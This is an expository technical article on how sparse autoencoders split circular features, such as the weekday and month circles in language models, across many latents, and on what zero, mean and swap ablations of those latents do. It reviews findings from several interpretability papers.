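# Circular and multidimensional features split across sparse autoencoder latents, and what setting one latent to zero does to them

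## Sparse autoencoders, latents and setting a latent to zero

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to break down the internal state of another, usually a language model. At each layer, the language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers called an activation. The SAE approximates that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. A latent is the number that multiplies one fixed direction in the dictionary, and it is zero for most tokens. Researchers name each latent after the text on which it is active. They test these names by changing latents, most simply by setting one to zero, and then running the rest of the model.

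Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a latent that is active on the word "Wednesday" and almost nothing else. Setting this latent to zero often hardly changes the language model's answer to which day comes two days after Wednesday, even though a researcher might label the latent "Wednesday" and expect the model to lose that ability. One reason is that language models seem to represent the weekdays as points on a circle, which an SAE tends to cover with several latents, each active on one stretch.

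### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. The activation that many SAEs decompose is the value of this vector at one layer and one token. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still popular for experiments, the vector has 768 numbers.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for whatever is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

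$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for one concept and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on the current input. What the model itself represents, in one dimension or several, is a feature. (Many papers also call latents "features", which causes a good deal of confusion.) The strong version of the hypothesis holds that every feature is a direction of this kind, the weak version that some are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the weekday and month circles among the counterexamples to the strong version.

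Researchers disagree on how to word the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes two readings: that each feature lies along a one-dimensional direction, and that representations add together and scale. A circular feature is clearly hard to reconcile with the first reading, but much easier to reconcile with the second. An SAE is built on both, because it describes each activation as a sum of single directions at varying strengths.

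Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. This can work as long as only a few features are present at a time. Superposition would help explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

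### What an SAE computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into latents $z$, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $j$ of the matrix $W$ and entry $j$ of $b$ determine when latent $j$ is active and how strongly. The latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ along its decoder direction, the vector $d_j$.

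A latent's encoder matters as much as its decoder direction. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with SAEs for image models. Li made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoder rows among the latents, then removed a latent from the original and the latent with the identical direction from the copy. In every pair, the effects of the two removals on the image model's output differed by more than Li's tolerance, because the copy's latent was active in the wrong places.

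Training adjusts both halves to minimize

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which keeps most latents at zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. A count of active latents would be a more natural penalty, but a small change in $z_j$ almost never changes the count, so gradient descent can't use it. Training could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening every $d_j$ to match, so SAE builders usually fix the decoder directions at length one.

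This loss does not include the model's predictions, so a latent can help reconstruct activations without affecting what the model does next. Finding out whether it has an effect requires intervening on it.

Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neuron activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using SAEs of up to 131,072 latents, although most of their analysis concerns one with 4,096. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

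Gao and colleagues also dropped the L1 penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. This avoids shrinkage, a known problem in which the L1 penalty lowers the values of latents that should be strongly active. When they froze the decoder and refitted the values of the active latents for the best reconstruction, the values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs.

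A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of active latents, though some tokens presumably need more than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from one token to the next. JumpReLU SAEs, another common type, learn a threshold for each latent and output zero below it. These choices affect what a zero means. In a ReLU SAE, latent $j$ is zero when its score is negative, whereas in a TopK SAE it can be zero even with a positive score, because $k$ other latents scored higher.

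### The error term and zero ablation

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. The leftover is the error term, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, and with it the decomposition becomes exact:

$$x = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \varepsilon.$$

Zero ablation of latent $j$ deletes one term from this sum and leaves the rest alone:

$$x' = x - z_j d_j.$$

The later layers then run on $x'$ instead of $x$. Because $d_j$ has length one, the edit moves the activation by a distance of $z_j$, so it changes nothing on tokens where the latent was already zero. The other latents keep their values because researchers don't rerun the encoder. They usually repeat the subtraction at every token, using that token's $z_j$.

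There is a cruder way to do it, which is to zero the latent, run the decoder and give the model whatever comes out. That produces

$$\hat{x} - z_j d_j = x - z_j d_j - \varepsilon,$$

and so deletes the error along with the latent. The error can be far from negligible. In the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M, it accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations, and removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. Gao and colleagues measured the cost in GPT-4 by substituting the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE, with no latent ablated. GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. (The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which takes the damage from zeroing the entire activation as its reference point. Zeroing the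 entire activation is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it.)

If the error $\varepsilon$ is removed along with the latent, a comparison with the untouched model mixes two effects, and removing the error may do much more damage than removing the latent. Comparing with a model that runs on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ avoids this, but that model is already degraded. Keeping the error is cleaner, though it has a drawback in SAEs with an L1 penalty. If shrinkage has made $z_j$ too small, $\varepsilon$ contains some of what the latent should have accounted for, and zero ablation leaves it in place.

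### Mean ablation and swaps

Zero is one possible replacement value among many. Write $r_j$ for the baseline, the value that goes in place of $z_j$. The general edit is then

$$x' = x + (r_j - z_j)\, d_j,$$

which is the form that Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use for mean ablation. Setting $r_j = 0$ gives zero ablation. In mean ablation, $r_j$ is the latent's average over some dataset. In a swap, which the literature also calls resample ablation or patching, $r_j$ is the value that the latent takes on another input.

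Suppose the Wednesday latent has the value 5 in sentences about Wednesday and 0 in sentences about the other six days, and the dataset contains equally many sentences about each day. The latent's mean over the dataset is then 5/7, or about 0.7.

| Intervention | Baseline | Edit in a Wednesday sentence | Edit in a Friday sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $-5\,d_j$ | none |
| Mean ablation | 0.7 | $-4.3\,d_j$ | $+0.7\,d_j$ |
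| Swap from a Friday sentence | 0 | $-5\,d_j$ | none |
| Swap from a Wednesday sentence | 5 | none | $+5\,d_j$ |

Mean ablation changes the Friday sentence, even though the latent was inactive there. Its effect also depends heavily on the dataset. Over general text, where Wednesdays are rare, the mean would be close to zero and the first two rows would be nearly the same. Depending on the partner, a swap can match zero ablation exactly, do nothing, or add Wednesday to a sentence that had none.

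The baselines also differ in what they remove. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean ablation and swaps delete the information that varies across the dataset and preserve whatever is constant. For example, if a single latent's activation $z_j$ is 3 on every input, its mean and any swapped value are also 3, so mean ablation and swaps change nothing, while zero ablation still subtracts $3\,d_j$.

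Swaps are noisy because the result depends on which alternative prompt supplies the replacement output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) swapped the outputs of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 15 alternative prompts for each case. The effects of single swaps varied a lot, but averaged over the 15 prompts, the swap cancelled the layer's direct contribution to the answer.

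### What researchers use it for

Researchers most often set a latent to zero to test whether it matters. Bricken and colleagues subtracted a latent that was active mainly on Arabic script throughout a passage. The model got worse at predicting the Arabic characters, and the only predictions that improved were for punctuation shared with other scripts. Gao and colleagues zeroed the latents of GPT-2 small one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the vocabulary during the following tokens. A typical latent affected 10 to 14% of the possible outputs by their measure, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

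How much zeroing a latent changes the activation is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's output. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They had ranked latents by their statistical association with the answer. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. They picked this example afterwards, but their broader results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, a simple regression on the latents correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17 to 35% of the ablations that had any effect.

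The average effect of zeroing a latent can depend heavily on which latents are included. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a mean effect of 0.097 nats per prediction (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for zeroing each of the 50 top-ranked latents in a GPT-2 SAE. The mean for the top 50 fell to 0.013 when the ranking excluded the roughly 2% of latents most closely aligned with the activations' first principal component.

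A second use is building circuits, which are maps of the parts of a model that together produce some behavior. Marks and colleagues scored each latent by how much an intervention on it would change the model's output, and kept those with high scores. They estimated most of these effects from gradients, because a separate run for every latent would take too long. They used all three baselines. For matched inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they swapped values between the two. Where they had only single inputs, they used zero as the baseline. To check a finished circuit, they set everything outside it to its mean. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons.

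The third use is removing a concept, which is what the Wednesday researcher wants to do. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test set, its predictions matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%. They found a circuit of 67 latents behind its decisions, judged by hand that 55 of them were unrelated to profession, and set all 55 to zero. The match with gender then fell to 54.0%, close to chance, and the match with profession rose to 88.5%.

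## The circles that models use for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for groups of SAE latents with similar decoder directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group's latents alone and plotted them in two dimensions. In one group the weekdays lay around a circle in calendar order, and in another the months did.

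A plot of the seven weekdays in a circle is weak evidence on its own that a model represents them with one two-dimensional feature. If the model gave each day its own direction, perpendicular to the other six, the days would also form a regular heptagon when projected onto the right plane. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a way to distinguish one two-dimensional feature from several one-dimensional features plotted together.

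### Irreducible features

They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a vector of $d_f$ numbers to every input in some set. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of these vectors splits them into two simpler parts, $a$ and $b$. This can happen in two ways. The parts may be statistically independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

A place's latitude and longitude are roughly like this. They usually occur together, but one reveals little about the other, so they count as two features. Alternatively, the feature may be a mixture, in which $b$ is exactly zero on some share $w$ of the inputs:

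$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b).$$

Here $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$, and the two terms must not overlap. If no rotation and shift produces either kind of split, the feature is irreducible.

A one-hot code, which has one number per day and sets exactly one of them to 1, fails the test. The Monday number is zero on six days out of seven, so the code is a mixture of "Monday" and "some other day", which never occur together. A circle passes the test because its coordinates aren't independent: a point's position along one axis leaves at most two possible positions along the perpendicular axis. The circle also isn't a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points.

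Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues softened the definition into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b).$$

Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, so independent parts give a score of zero. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band:

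$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index (despite the name) and a low mixture index.

The weekday group in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. For comparison, a one-hot code for the weekdays would have a mixture index of at least 6/7, or 0.86, and an evenly filled circle would have one of about 0.22. The real weekdays fall in between, somewhat nearer the circle. They also did well against the other groups. On a score that combines both indices, the weekdays ranked 9th out of 1,000 groups, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. (The months fall to 105th if the two indices are combined differently.)

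Engels and colleagues computed the indices on two-dimensional slices of each group, so the indices can't rule out a one-hot code by themselves. Seven perpendicular directions, projected onto a plane as a heptagon, would have a mixture index of about 0.29, which is better than the index for the real weekdays. The calendar order is evidence against a one-hot code, since seven perpendicular directions give no reason for Tuesday to sit next to Wednesday.

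### Weekday and month arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts that require counting forward through the calendar, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and gaps of one to seven days make 49 weekday prompts, and twelve starting months and gaps of one to twelve months make 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekday prompts correct (of 49) | Month prompts correct (of 144) |
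|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing among the valid answers would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do either task even though it represents both weekdays and months on circles. Mistral missed all seven prompts with a gap of seven days, even though the answer is the day in the question. Both of the larger models also failed at the same arithmetic in plain notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

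### Moving an activation around the circle

The main experiment changes the day in an activation by moving it to a different point on the circle. For the weekday prompts it works like this:

1. Choose a layer and collect the activation on the day token, such as "Monday", from all 49 prompts. Reduce each activation to its five largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Call the matrix that does this $U$.
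2. Number the days from 0 to 6. Fit a linear map $P$ from the five components to two numbers, so that day $\alpha$ lands as close as possible to $\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = (\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$. This map is the circular probe.
3. Pick another day, $\alpha'$, and set the activation's position in the probe's plane to $\mathrm{circle}(\alpha')$.
4. Set everything outside that plane to its average over the 49 prompts.
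5. Run the remaining layers and compare the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) of the old answer and the new one.

Steps 3 and 4 together amount to

$$x^* = \bar{x} + U^\top P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - P U \bar{x}\big),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and the pseudoinverse $P^{+}$ turns the two circle coordinates back into five components.

The averaging in step 4 makes the test much stricter. A model may store several copies of the same information, and later layers could use any copy of the original day left elsewhere in the activation. Averaging removes those copies but, like any mean ablation, keeps what the prompts share, presumably including the fact that the token is a weekday. The new position comes only from the label $\alpha'$, not from another prompt's activation, so it can't carry over any other information about another prompt.

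Engels and colleagues tried every alternative day and month, for a total of 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions per layer. They compared the results with whole-layer patching, which replaces the entire activation on the day token with the one from a prompt about the new day. This should have close to the largest effect that any edit at this token can have. In the early layers, intervening on the circle worked almost as well. It usually worked better than replacing the five principal components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, perhaps because the rest still contained some information about the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token and an edit to the original token comes too late.

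This experiment used the weekday labels to choose its plane. Engels and colleagues also tried the plane they had found from SAE latents at layer 8 of Mistral, although they still needed labels to fit a circle within it. They subtracted the new answer's logit from the old answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger intervention. The average was -2.01 for the SAE plane and -2.58 for the ordinary circular probe, which correspond to odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favor of the new answer.

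The SAE plane transferred better to another layer. At layer 6, the probe from the layer 8 SAE plane still gave -2.32, while the ordinary probe from layer 8 gave 0.029 and had practically stopped working. For ablating latents, the paper's most important result is probably that the weekday latents, taken as a group, recover a plane that the model uses.

It's less clear that the model does its arithmetic on the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the circle on the day token throughout the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. But that model combines the day and the gap on the final token, at layer 18, and no circle for the answer appears there until layers 22 to 25.

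At layer 18, the model does ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that holds the sum in "6+8=" and copied it into month prompts. The model then answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Copying from month prompts into additions produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, an error that appeared repeatedly. The model uses circles for this addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12.

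Engels and colleagues described the weekday and month circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That claim now looks too strong, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. The model seems to use the circle to store the day given in the prompt, but not to compute the answer by rotating around it. Their interventions fit this reading well, since they all changed the stored day.

### Whether anything lies between the days

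In the plots from SAE latents, the days form clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with no points between neighboring clusters. Engels and colleagues tested whether positions along the arcs between the clusters are meaningful. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Wednesday" and "very late on Wednesday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The "very early" version of each day shifted towards the day before, and the "very late" version towards the day after.

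Whether the circle is continuous affects whether it meets the definition of irreducible. Seven exact points would strictly count as a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Continuity also affects whether the circle should be considered one feature. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested that if "midnight on Tuesday" fell between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence for a single multidimensional feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional ones.

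Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with controls in *Spokes, not a Ring* and came to the opposite conclusion. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined each weekday with 22 different clock times. Early and late hours shifted the day in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation with clock time (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

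They also checked whether the model uses the small shift that does exist. Given a prompt like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation on "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighboring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same size along the direction that separates late from early, which lies outside the plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

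To test whether the arcs represent uncertainty about the day, Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" favored one day. As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved towards the center of the ring, and at an even split they were 21 to 27% closer to it. They stayed lined up with one of the two days and did not move around the ring to the other.

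I find the case for seven separate states stronger than that for a continuous ring, mainly because the early and late shifts look so much like the rainy ones. The question is still open, though, because in Mistral's SAE plots "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues didn't test words like these; they read activations only on names of single days or at the end of sentences about them. Weekdays are also an unusually discrete concept, and a continuous concept such as color could well behave differently.

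Seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle are quite unlike a one-hot code, in which any two different days have a cosine similarity of zero. On the circle, neighboring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, measured from the center, so Wednesday's direction overlaps substantially with Tuesday's and Thursday's.

### The ring and the cone

A circle shows which day is present but not how strongly. In the SAE reconstructions, Engels and colleagues usually found the circle in the second and third principal components. The first component was an intensity direction, and points with higher intensity lay farther from the center of the circle, so they concluded that the shape is best thought of as a cone.

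Olah's note for Anthropic arrives at the same shape from theory. The curved set of points that a feature's values occupy is a feature manifold. If a feature becomes stronger simply by scaling up its vector, then every point on the manifold lies on a ray, and moving down all the rays at once shrinks the entire manifold to a single point. For a circle, the rays form a cone. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the general case as

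$$x = \sum_f \rho_f\, v_f, \qquad \|v_f\| = 1,$$

where $\rho_f$ is the intensity of feature $f$ and the unit vector $v_f$ gives its value. If every $v_f$ is constant, this is the usual sum of fixed directions. For weekdays, an idealized version of the term in the sum is

$$\rho\,(h,\; r\cos\theta,\; r\sin\theta),$$

with the angle $\theta$ giving the day. At its usual intensity, say $\rho = 1$, the feature traces a ring of radius $r$ at height $h$. At $\rho = 0$ it is at the tip of the cone, where no weekday is present. (The tip need not be the zero vector of activation space, since a constant offset can shift it.)

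The center of the ring is $(h, 0, 0)$, the average of the seven days at full intensity. It represents a weekday, but no particular one. Setting the two circle coordinates to zero moves an activation to this center, and it reaches the tip only if the intensity is also removed. The averages in the circular-probe experiment are never near the tip, because they come from prompts that all contain a weekday.

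A circle only approximates the shape of these features. When Modell and colleagues scaled Mistral's weekday and month reconstructions to length one and plotted them in three dimensions, the loops bent up and down along the third. They suggest that such bends let the next layer read more from a feature with a linear map. For example, if the days formed a flat heptagon, a single linear readout with a cutoff could pick out neighboring days such as Saturday and Sunday, but not Monday and Thursday alone. With enough extra dimensions, it could pick out any set of days.

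### Other curved features

Modell and colleagues found similar shapes for other concepts. In OpenAI's text embeddings (vectors that summarize whole passages), color names form a loop in the order of the color wheel, and the dates of the year form another. In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 lie along a winding curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

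Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modeled the representation of a number $a$ from 0 to 99 as a line combined with four circles, which they call a generalized helix:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}.$$

The helix has nine terms, one for the line and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods $T$. They fitted it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B and, as with the weekdays, tested it by intervention. For addition in GPT-J, replacing the activation on a number with its helix fit raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation and 6.13 for nine principal components. But the principal components did better than the helix on three of the six tasks, including integer division, so the helix probably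 doesn't capture everything the models use to represent numbers.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for temperature, age and color as well as days of the week. When they moved activations smoothly between the average positions of neighboring values, the model's output also changed smoothly. They admit that calling these shapes "manifolds" is partly hopeful, since nobody has shown that they meet the strict mathematical definition.

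Nobody yet knows how common such features are. Engels and colleagues looked through roughly 2,000 groups of latents in Mistral by hand and found clearly irreducible features only for weekdays and months. They couldn't tell whether other such features are rare, have too many dimensions to show up in two-dimensional plots, or were missed by their grouping method.

The circle for months, at least, plausibly comes from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry produces a circle in simple word-embedding models. The circle still appears without the sentences that mention two months together, because other words also carry information about the season. *From Data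 Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports a month circle found without a language model, using principal component analysis of which months occur in the same Wikipedia passages.

### Whether these features are linear

The first version of the Engels paper, from 2024, was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Other researchers objected to the word "Linear" because a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. A model can write a point into that plane and read it back out with matrix multiplication, as it can with a single direction. Engels and colleagues agreed. They now say that their features are linear in that they lie in a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

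The original wording caused part of the trouble. Lee and colleagues trace the current use of "linear representation hypothesis" to a 2022 paper. Olah, who worked on that paper, wrote in the Anthropic note that its definition had conflated the two readings of the hypothesis, and that addition and scaling matter more than one-dimensionality. Interpretability methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but researchers would have to rethink a great deal if addition or scaling failed.

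Adding the representations of two quantities does not always reproduce how a model represents them together. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how models represent the mean and standard deviation of a distribution. Adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the standard deviation did not reproduce the activations for combinations of the two, possibly because the quantities interact.

A position on a circle is one-dimensional, because one angle specifies it, but a single direction doesn't adequately describe the circle. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) separates the dimension of a concept from the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains its manifold. A flat circle needs a plane, and a bent loop needs at least three dimensions. No single direction in any of these subspaces can distinguish all seven days and also give them equivalent positions.

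A set of single directions might still be enough to describe these circles. For any given day, the weekday feature reduces to one ray, which behaves exactly like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues similarly that curved shapes should be recoverable from sets of one-dimensional features. It reconstructs several such shapes from small sets of latents in an SAE with about 131,000 latents, using which latents were active together rather than how similar their directions were. If Gupta and colleagues are right about the seven separate states, seven rays could describe the weekdays fairly well. A continuous circle, as Olah points out, would have infinitely many rays, with no reason to prefer one set over another.

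## Why training spreads one feature over many latents

An SAE has finitely many directions, so it can include only some of the infinitely many rays of a continuous circle. It could instead use two axes, which are enough to locate any point in a plane. Experiments on artificial data show which solution training tends to find.

### SAEs trained on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues trained small ReLU SAEs, with a sparsity penalty of weight 0.1, on points spread evenly around a circle of radius one. Each point's two coordinates served as an activation, so no language model was involved.

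With only two latents, both have to be active on practically every point. Latents can't be negative, so two directions starting from the center would reach only the wedge between them. The trained SAE gets around this with its decoder bias, which moves the starting point away from the center. If the two directions are the axes, an exact solution is

$$b_{\mathrm{dec}} = (-1,-1), \qquad z_1 = 1+\cos\theta, \qquad z_2 = 1+\sin\theta.$$

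The activations of these latents add up to 2 on average. Engels and colleagues report a sparsity loss of 1.93, about what one would expect after a little shrinkage.

With ten latents, the bias stays near zero and the directions spread around the circle. Only some latents are active on any point, and the sparsity loss falls to 1.27 in one run and 1.28 in another.

Most of this saving may come from having latent directions on every side of the circle, rather than from dividing it finely. With four latents, one in each direction along each axis, the activations would sum to $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$. This averages $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, and the ten-latent SAEs did no better.

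Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) provide better evidence for fine division in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They also trained ReLU SAEs on a circle, with increasing numbers of latents. The total loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs covered the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. It could take dozens of latents for the loss to level off.

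### How many directions a curved feature needs

The number of latents needed to cover a circle depends heavily on how many can be active at once. Suppose only one can, and that $N$ directions are evenly spaced. The worst-placed points lie halfway between two directions, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each, and the best reconstruction of such a point misses it by $\sin(\pi/N)$ times the radius. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius requires

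$$\sin(\pi/N) \le 0.1,$$

which takes 32 directions. Keeping it within 1% takes 315.

Two directions can reconstruct every point exactly if their coordinates can be negative and active together. Ordinary latents can't be negative, but three of them, 120 degrees apart, can also reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. Allowing a second active latent per point therefore shrinks the dictionary from 32 directions to three and removes the error.

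These counts assume a continuous circle. Seven separate weekdays would need only seven directions.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the count to more dimensions. Suppose a feature lies in a subspace of $d$ dimensions, and its values are vectors of length $t$ that fill at least a patch of the sphere of that radius. The SAE can combine at most $k$ directions for any one value, with $k$ smaller than $d$, and the error must never exceed $\varepsilon$. Then the number of directions $N$ satisfies

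$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the patch.

The proof compares areas. The values that a given set of $k$ directions can reconstruct within $\varepsilon$ form a thin band on the sphere, whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose the set, and together the bands must cover the patch. Solving for $N$ gives the bound.

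The table shows how much the bound grows when the permitted error becomes ten times smaller.

| Dimensions of the subspace ($d$) | Directions active at once ($k$) | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1 | 100 times |
| 3 | 2 | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 times |

Once $k$ reaches $d$, the problem disappears, because $d$ perpendicular directions reconstruct everything exactly. (The bound also permits negative coefficients, with which 16 directions would do the work of the 32 above. Ordinary latents can't need fewer directions than the bound requires.)

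This result shows what an SAE can represent, but it doesn't determine how many latents training will use for each value. SAEs often have dozens of latents active on a token, so they could usually use two for the weekday.

### Why the L1 penalty works against a small basis

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that training with an L1 penalty won't settle on the compact solution. They consider one feature on its own and the loss

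$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

with the best possible values of $z_j$ for every activation. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Start with the ideal dictionary for the feature, a basis of $d$ perpendicular directions of length one. The loss then splits into a separate problem for each coordinate.
2. Because of shrinkage, the best value of each latent falls short of the true coordinate by exactly $\lambda$, provided the coordinate is larger than $\lambda$ to begin with.
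3. The $d$ shortfalls are perpendicular to each other, so together they leave a residual of length $\lambda\sqrt{d}$. A single latent pointing straight at the activation would leave a residual of only $\lambda$.
4. Activating a further latent reduces the loss whenever the dot product of its direction with the residual is greater than $\lambda$. For the diagonal direction, which makes equal angles with all the axes, this product is $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ wherever every coordinate is positive and larger than $\lambda$.

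So adding a latent along the diagonal lowers the loss on some activations and raises it on none. For example, on a circle of radius one with $\lambda = 0.1$, the point at 45 degrees has both coordinates equal to 0.707. If the dictionary contains only the two axes, each latent takes the value 0.607 and the loss is 0.131. If it also contains the diagonal, the diagonal latent takes the value 0.9, the other two are zero, and the loss is 0.095.

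The reduction in loss is smaller when averaged over the whole circle. Two axes with signed coefficients give an average loss of about 0.118, and no dictionary can get below 0.095, so even tiling the circle with unlimited latents would reduce the loss by only about a fifth. This fits the slight improvement that Michaud and colleagues saw.

Dalili and Mahdavi's main theorem concerns an SAE that has the basis and a spare latent, which is inactive where all the coordinates are positive. As the spare latent's direction turns towards the diagonal, the loss stays constant at first and then falls, so the basis can't be the dictionary with the lowest loss. However, gradient descent has no slope to follow until the spare latent has turned far enough to become active. The theorem shows that a continuous path leads to a better dictionary, but not that training will take that path.

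They then argue, more informally, that directions keep accumulating until every value has a latent within an angle of roughly $\lambda/t$. The SAE would then be in the worst case of the covering bound, with one active latent per value and a number of latents that grows exponentially with $d$.

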